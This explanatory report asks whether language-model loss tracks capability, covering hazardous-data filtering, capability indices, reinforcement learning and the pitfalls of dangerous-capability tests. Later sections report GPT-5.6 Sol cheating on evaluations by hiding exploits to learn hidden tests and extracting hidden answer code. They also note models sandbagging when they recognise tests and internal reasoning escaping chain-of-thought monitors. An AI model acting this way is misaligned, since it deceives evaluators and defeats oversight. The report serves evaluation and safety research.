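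Evo 2 did predict the excluded genomes badly and fail the developers' task-based tests, but it would be a mistake to infer that it had learned nothing relevant. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages, the loss did not reflect everything in the model's internal representations. One plausible explanation for Evo 2 is that viral proteins obey the same chemistry as proteins from organisms in the training data, so the model could learn some of what matters about viruses without being trained on them.

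### Removing hazardous text from language models

Filtering seems to have worked better in language models, at least for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

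The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless subject matter that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, so they dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a version that counts the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, which makes it a task-based test scored using loss. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge was unaffected.

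The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. This was more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. A search tool could supply that information, so a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still be able to help someone who has access to that knowledge. None of the defences withstood every combination of attacks that the researchers tried.

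Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect at Anthropic. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Filtering reduced the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent and preserved their useful abilities.

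More precise filters may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens reduced unwanted abilities as much as removing whole documents, and did less damage to the abilities developers wanted to keep. This fits the idea that some tokens matter far more than others, in training as well as in solutions.

Evo 2 and *Deep Ignorance* are hard to compare because the Evo 2 tests measured how well a model had learned statistical patterns in genomes, while the *Deep Ignorance* tests measured how well models answered factual questions. This may explain much of the difference in results. A model can't easily work out an experimental finding from unrelated text, so removing the documents that report it removes the knowledge. But a model can learn general patterns from many sources, so if a filter removes one source, the model can still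 learn them from the others.

Outsiders often can't tell what a company has filtered. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that large companies reveal very little about their pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

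### What domain loss can establish

A model's loss on a particular text determines how likely the model is to write out that text, given its opening. For a passage of 100 tokens, the probability is e^(−100L), where L is the average loss in nats per token. At a loss of 3, the probability is about 1 in 10^130, so the model will not reproduce the passage unaided. At 0.5, a low loss for most text, it is still only about 2 in 10^22. At 0.01, it is 37 percent, and the model has probably memorised the passage.

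Loss supports much weaker inferences about ability when it indicates neither memorisation nor ignorance. A low loss on hazardous text shows that the model has learned many of the subject's regularities, which may include technical facts but also vocabulary and the standard phrases of scientific papers. Comparing this loss with the loss on harmless text from the same field helps separate knowledge of the facts from knowledge of the style, since a model that knows only the style should predict the technical details of both about equally badly. If the loss on held-out passages is still low after this comparison, evaluators have good reason to run task-based tests, but they don't yet know whether the model gets the decisive steps right.

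A high loss on text from a dangerous domain is evidence only that the model has not absorbed the details of that text. This evidence is stronger if a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data has a much lower loss. A high loss can't rule out useful information in the model's internal representations, knowledge of the same subject in another language or format, or an ability to use documents that someone supplies. A model that is usually right can also have a high loss if it is overconfident when it is wrong.

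Domain loss is therefore better for triggering further tests than for showing that a model is safe. Even as a trigger it can fail, because a model may improve greatly on a few decisive tokens while its average loss on the subject hardly changes. These limits are most serious for models with public weights, such as Evo 2, because a high domain loss measured at release no longer applies once someone has trained the model further.

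## Do frontier models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Most of the evidence comes from small models or models with public weights. The companies that train the most capable models have rarely published the models' loss, so outsiders had little way to check whether loss tracks ability in those models too. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released loss figures for several generations of their models, which outsiders can compare with the same models' task scores.

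### Two companies publish their loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Private code has an advantage over public exams, whose questions often end up in training data. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, the developers of GPT-4.5 moved away from public benchmarks for this reason and relied on held-out sources such as OpenAI's codebase.

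Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the switch to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

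METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.022 nats makes the actual next token about 2 percent more probable on average, and a fall of 0.156 nats makes it 17 percent more probable.

The steeper slope rests on only a few models. The fit has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), and OpenAI supplied about a dozen points, most of them from before the bend. The fit also leaves out the internal model, although that model's low loss is consistent with a steeper slope. Because the horizontal axis shows release dates, a model released long after it was trained appears later than it should. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would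 help show whether OpenAI lowered its loss by using more compute or by training better.

A faster fall in loss doesn't translate directly into faster growth in ability, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how low the loss on this code could go. Suppose it falls from 0.90 to 0.75. That drop removes a quarter of the avoidable loss if a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.30, but half if its loss would be 0.60. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

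Anthropic responded on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

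The two curves are on different scales because each company measures loss on its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that readers can therefore compare the slopes but not the levels. If one company's programmers write more repetitive code, its models will have a lower loss without being better at anything. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable. If both companies cut their avoidable loss by a tenth in a year, one starting from 0.50 nats and the other from 0.30, the first curve falls by 0.05 and the second by 0.03, though both made the same proportional progress. It is safer to measure how much each company's curve has steepened over time.

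### How a capability index is fitted

Comparing loss with ability requires a measure of ability that covers many tasks. Researchers usually choose the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, or Anthropic's version of it, the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, traces both to a paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Both indexes rely on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions.

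The method gives each model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s. It then assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models don't have to take every benchmark, because two models with none in common can be compared through other models that took some of each one's benchmarks. Anthropic's version adds the company's internal benchmarks to public ones, so outsiders can't fully reproduce it.

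The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a steepness of 0.1.

| Benchmark difficulty | Model at 127 | Model at 137 | Model at 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| 140 | 21% | 43% | 71% |
| 160 | 4% | 9% | 25% |

Raising ability from 137 to 149 adds 10 percentage points on the easiest benchmark, 28 on the middle one and 16 on the hardest. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. A ten-point increase is therefore the same "amount" of ability everywhere on the scale only in the sense that the formula treats it that way.

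Small differences in ECI mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Models with similar scores can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index restricted to software engineering, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164.

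### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan used the index to show what loss leaves out. Oaoage gives these figures from his comparison:

| Model | Loss of its base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
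| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, but their losses differ by only 0.002 nats. In the invented example, a 22-point gap is the difference between scoring 21 and 71 percent on the middle benchmark. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which GPT-4o does not normally do.

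GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third on the index. It scores 10 points above GPT-4o, so its better pretraining did come with better results, but it scores 12 points below o3. An evaluator who ranked the four by loss would have picked the wrong model as the most capable.

The Claude models differ by less. The 3-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise, but the 10-point gap between 3.5 and 3.7 is less likely to be. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about eight months after 3.5, and it was the company's first model with an optional extended reasoning mode.

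This is consistent with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and the same loss have about the same abilities. They compared models straight after pretraining, while Kaplan compared finished products. The losses in the table are only for the base models from which those products were built.

The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more computing power on each answer. A model that has learned to reason at length needs that extra computing power to show what it can do, so it would be hard to divide the 22 points among these changes.

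Training runs that start from a single base model give cleaner evidence. Microsoft AI (2026) tracked MAI-Thinking-1 through many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 rose on a mathematics competition, on hard programming problems, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. The increase was roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the number of steps added about the same number of points. Every point on those curves came from the same base model, so the base model's loss was the same throughout.

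### How much progress happens at constant loss?

A handful of pairs can't show how large this effect usually is. Ivanov estimated it from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. The estimate uses a linear formula,

ECI = a − bL + ct

where L is the base model's loss, corrected for its tokenizer, and t is the date on which the finished model came out. The constant c is the number of points that models gain per year when their loss stays the same. The wide range of sizes helps to separate the two effects, because a small recent model can have the same loss as a larger, older one.

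Ivanov found that c, the yearly improvement in score at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved about 52 percent as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. Loss and release date together explained 90 percent of the variance in the models' scores. Of the robustness checks, restricting the sample to one developer changed the estimate most, but 52 percent was within the margin of error in every check.

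OpenAI's models gained far more at constant loss. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the 22-point gain took less than a year. Much of the discrepancy is probably because all 19 of Ivanov's models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the large one-time gain from teaching a model to reason at length. Even so, o3 scored 6.5 points above o1, and both are reasoning models released within months of each other. Ivanov is unsure whether the open-weight result applies to the leading companies.

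The constant c also includes anything besides post-training that improved scores between early 2025 and mid-2026 without lowering loss. If developers increasingly trained their models on tasks resembling the benchmarks, c would include the resulting gains, even if they were of little use elsewhere. The straight-line formula could distort the estimate too. If a given reduction in loss adds more points when loss is already low, and newer models tend to have lower loss, the formula may attribute some of the effect of loss to the date.

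Still, by this estimate, two open-weight models with the same loss, released a year apart, would typically differ by about 7 points. A gap that large would be hard to explain if loss alone determined what a finished model can do.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use what it already learned in pretraining, loss might still indicate the best performance anyone could get from the base model. Raschka describes post-training as giving access to knowledge, which fits this view. But if reinforcement learning teaches abilities the base model lacked, even an accurate measurement of loss won't reflect everything the finished model can do.

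In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

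Both results can hold at once. In a hypothetical case, a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 90 percent and reduces its chance on the other to zero.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who will use its first answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check 256 answers and keep one that works.

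Two replies from 2025 challenged the conclusion. Wen and colleagues objected to the measure because a base model, given enough attempts, can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier training runs had been too short. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve at every number of attempts they tested.

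Microsoft AI's results don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones, although its runs were long and it didn't train its model to imitate other models' answers. It reported success rates on single attempts, which should rise in either case.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report gives some evidence that the gains are partly specific to what developers train for. Three of its four measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. A large increase in general ability should have shown up there too, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

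For long tasks, the distinction between bringing out an existing ability and adding a new one matters less than it seems. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 10^15, so no realistic number of attempts would produce a success. If reinforcement learning raises the chance at each step to 98 percent, the model completes the task 36 percent of the time. For anyone worried about what the model might do, it has gained a new ability, even if the training only brought out its existing ability to do each step.

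Loss would be a poor guide to this change even if Yue and colleagues are right. The base model's loss is the same before and after the training, but the training takes the model from always failing in practice to often succeeding.

### Is OpenAI's sudden improvement real?

OpenAI's faster fall in loss since February 2026 might partly reflect the text OpenAI uses to measure it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, raised this concern after Pachocki published the chart. Developers have emphasized code more in recent models. A model trained on more code will usually predict held-out code better, so its loss on OpenAI's sample could fall much faster than on other subjects.

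Other evidence suggests that changes in training data can have large effects. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public training text from different years. They measured how much compute each combination saved in runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the results by scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks because, as they explain, loss on one fixed dataset can't fairly compare models trained on different data. OpenAI has very likely changed its training data since GPT-3.5, in which case its chart makes that kind of comparison.

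Ivanov's results partly count against Ord's concern. Losses on different kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the estimate of progress at constant loss was almost the same whether it used web text, code or miscellaneous text. An emphasis on code therefore doesn't seem to have made loss on code misleading for those models. But Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or compare how fast loss had fallen on each kind of text. OpenAI may still have changed its training data more sharply than the developers of open-weight models did. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the shape of the curve, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

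OpenAI could largely settle whether the improvement was general by publishing loss on text other than code. If that loss also began to fall several times faster in early 2026, the improvement was general. Otherwise, the curve would still be informative about programming, including the kind needed to attack computer systems, but not about ability as a whole. Magnusson and colleagues measured loss on hundreds of domains to avoid relying on one kind of text.

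The improvement may also be real, but the faster pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. On gw's reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had for larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

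This account is speculative, as gw acknowledges, but it fits the long flat stretch before the bend. If it is right, the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If instead AI systems are now speeding up OpenAI's research, the fast decline could continue or become faster. Results from the next few models should help distinguish these explanations.

### Why the capability indices kept to their trend

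Loss and capability indices began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts) began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat throughout this period. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but there was no matching change in ECI.

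The acceleration in the index also came at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models showed no sign of one until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, at the time of its own acceleration. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were much weaker.

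The data on Anthropic can be interpreted in more than one way. METR's graph of AECI scores, which includes some unnamed models, has a recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with different selections of models. The results are reasonably consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope afterward. With so few points, the apparent date and size of a break depend a good deal on which models are included in the fit.

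On 5 December 2026, METR published a research note about the mismatch between OpenAI's loss and the indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the note's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. This could explain why loss broke its trend when ECI and another index, the MCI, did not. METR says the note has had less review than its usual research reports.

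A benchmark score depends not only on how well a model predicts each token but also on what it can do with thousands of them, including whether it can break a problem into parts, notice a mistake and try another approach. An invented example shows how progress in these two areas could produce the pattern:

| Period | Yearly gain from better prediction | Yearly gain from better use of many tokens | Yearly rise in the index |
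|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 3 points | 13 points | 16 points |
| 2026 | 12 points | 4 points | 16 points |

In this example, loss falls much faster in 2026 while the index keeps rising at the same rate.

A weakness of this explanation is that the two changes have to cancel almost exactly. That would be less of a coincidence if one partly caused the other. A model that can work out more before it produces its first token may gain less from writing out its reasoning, just as a person who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head gains less from pencil and paper. Alternatively, the benchmarks in the index may be poor at distinguishing the strongest models, the newest base models may not yet have had enough reinforcement learning to show what they can do, or loss on code may exaggerate OpenAI's progress, as Ord suspects.

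Evaluators could test METR's hypothesis by running each model at several token limits, from no written reasoning to very long answers. If the hypothesis is right, the newest models should have a large advantage at the lowest limits and gain less than older models as the limit rises. If the newest models do only slightly better at every limit, the explanation probably lies in the loss measurement.

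### Abilities that need no written reasoning

There is already some evidence about the lowest token limits. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. draganover collects further evidence for this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). Models built on lower-loss base models can do longer tasks when they must answer without written reasoning.

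GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal loss but very different scores because the tests let o3 write out its reasoning. The gap would probably shrink if o3 couldn't do this, because loss mainly reflects what a model can work out internally before each token. The evidence is consistent with METR's hypothesis, but it doesn't establish that the newest models gain less from writing out their reasoning.

For some safety purposes, ability without written reasoning matters more than the overall score. Many companies look for signs that a model is planning something harmful by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model that needs thousands of written tokens to plan a break-in leaves a record that a monitor can check, but one that can do the same planning internally may not. Draganover argues that lower loss is therefore a warning sign for this kind of monitoring,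 and asks all the leading companies to publish how their base models' loss relates to the length of task their finished models can do without written reasoning.

A model's design also affects how much it can reason without writing the reasoning down. Draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This allows more internal computation, and draganover says such changes can further increase the model's unwritten reasoning. Two models with equal loss but different designs might therefore differ in how much they can do without leaving a record.

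The flat trend in the indices is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Suppose one model solves a problem after writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and its successor solves it without writing any. Both get full marks on the benchmark and so get the same index score, but the successor is much harder to monitor. Evaluators can detect the difference by running the same tasks with and without written reasoning and reporting each success rate.

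## When do task tests misjudge a dangerous ability?

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may pass it under a different setup. For example, a model's success rate on the same tasks can differ depending on whether it reasons in writing, and testers make many other choices that can matter as much. A model may also pass a test without having the ability that the testers were looking for.

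### What a better setup adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its main training and sorts them into five types: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work into steps), choosing the best of several solutions, and generating new data for further training.

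The techniques help with different tasks, so the researchers converted the improvements into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40 percent alone and 50 percent with a browser, and a model trained with five times as much compute would score 50 percent without one. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is then five. Most of the techniques in the review had a gain of more than five on the relevant benchmarks, and some had more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Testing only the plain model would have underestimated what its users could do with it by about as much as testing a model trained with much less compute.

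Davidson and colleagues took these figures from existing work and ran no experiments of their own. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Developers have built many of these techniques into their products since 2023, so a test of a current model in its usual harness already includes much of the benefit, though not the benefit of techniques invented after the test.

Thinking time has become more important since that review. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 performs better, partly because it writes out long reasoning. If a tester sets the output limit too low, a model may run out of tokens before it finishes and get a failing score.

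Several modest improvements can add up to a large one. In a hypothetical task with ten steps, a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time completes the task in 3 percent of attempts. If a tool raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model completes the task in 35 percent of attempts, and someone who can make five attempts and recognise a good result succeeds 88 percent of the time. A tester who allowed one attempt without the tool would find that the model almost always fails.

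Good testers try to close this gap before they start scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Keeping the sets separate prevents them from tuning the setup to the tasks they score. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens.

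What outside testers can learn about a model depends on the access the company gives them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding harness, the model's raw reasoning, and a second version of the model, which the company called "railfree". METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. After a model's release, many more people have months to use it. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test.

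### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

When a model's weights are public, anyone can train it further, so testing only the released version is not enough. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

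Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below the "High" level of its safety policy in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below "High". On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

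This is far stronger evidence than a list of failed prompts, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But if the tests that placed o3 below the "High" level missed one of its abilities, gpt-oss could rank below o3 and still be dangerous. The result also holds only for the methods available in August 2025, while the weights are permanently public. Davidson and colleagues had already warned that later improvements would be hard to control because so many people could make them.

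The comparison with other open models instead measures how much one more release adds to what is already available. If every developer reasons this way, the best open model can become steadily more dangerous through a series of small steps.

### What a run of failures establishes

Suppose the setup is as good as anyone can make it and the model still fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one at which that chance is 5 percent:

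p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

This gives 26 percent for ten failures and 3 percent for a hundred. The table's last column shows what these rates would mean for someone who can make 100 attempts and needs only one to work.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | over 99.9% |
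| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or may even be zero. But a tester who wants 95 percent confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding needs to see about 5,800 failures in a row. Few evaluators can run that many trials of a task that takes an agent hours, so some estimate very small rates by less direct methods.

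The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and a tester learns little about other tasks from repeated attempts at one. For example, METR reports that among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If a model can always do 5 percent of the tasks in some dangerous field and never the others, a tester who picks 20 tasks at random and runs each one six times has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of seeing all 120 runs fail. Someone who treated the runs as 120 independent attempts would calculate that chance as 0.2 percent and wrongly rule out a 5 percent success rate. Testing more tasks would help much more than repeating the same ones.

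### Passing without the ability

False alarms often come from multiple-choice tests. On WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, whereas random guessing scores 25 percent. Suppose a model scores 60 percent. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows 47 percent of the answers. If it picks the longest option instead, it knows only 26 percent, and a tester who assumed random guessing would credit it with nearly twice the knowledge it has.

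Leaked test items can also inflate a model's score. If a model would answer 40 percent of fresh questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it scores 52 percent. Companies can't always tell whether a question was in their training data, because people copy and rephrase test items online. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and when it tests an open model through an outside provider, it requires that the provider store none of the data.

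Agents can also pass by cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR says its estimate for the model depends heavily on how it detects and treats such runs.

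Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 20 are cheating. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Harding and Sharadin would discard the 20 cheating runs because the model wasn't attempting the task, which gives 62.5 percent. A customer buying a coding assistant can reasonably count cheating as failure. A safety evaluator should hesitate to do so, because the model found and exploited a weakness in a computer system that its testers had missed. A cheating run may be good evidence of another dangerous ability even if it is poor evidence of the one being tested.

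METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning turned up many cases of cheating. Reviewing written reasoning will become less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Clean tasks and real work

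A test free of shortcuts, leaks and cheating can still exaggerate the danger if it leaves out things that make the real job hard. By mid-2025, for example, language models scored well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, one group with access to language models and the other with only ordinary internet sources. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

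The written tests had suggested that models would substantially help beginners, but the trial found no significant benefit. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when something has gone wrong and carry out the steps by hand, and a written test measures none of these skills.

But the trial is weak evidence that the models were harmless. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, so few that the models could have cut the completion rate to around a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, or nearly tripled it. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant. And the models in the trial are now well over a year old.

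*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial and the benchmarks rank the two models in the same order. Every participant used a model, so the speed-up doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working alone.

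Other comparisons with real work suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them hold the top places on Epoch's capability index. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. It later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

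Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's benchmark with data from real work. OpenAI and Google have published internal data on the length of task that their models complete 80 percent of the time in their employees' work. Naam estimated the lengths that METR's benchmark would predict for the same models, and they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

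Those ratios probably overstate the difference in ability. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from the models' scores on a capability index instead of measuring them directly. The 80 percent level is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do as described. If 15 percent of the tasks are impossible or too vague, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Still, Faisal notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI itself reported worse results on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) covers the same week's evidence.

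How much a task test should reassure anyone depends on the danger. An attacker who wants to break into a computer has a clear goal and can check whether each attempt worked, so the real job resembles the benchmark. Producing a biological weapon, however, requires materials, equipment and manual skill, which a written test leaves out.

### When the best models pass nearly everything

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, so better models cannot score noticeably higher. The usual remedy is to write a harder one. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that after models saturated MMLU, MMLU's lead author helped create Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. The best score on the new exam was 13.4 percent at the time and 44.7 percent by the spring of 2026.

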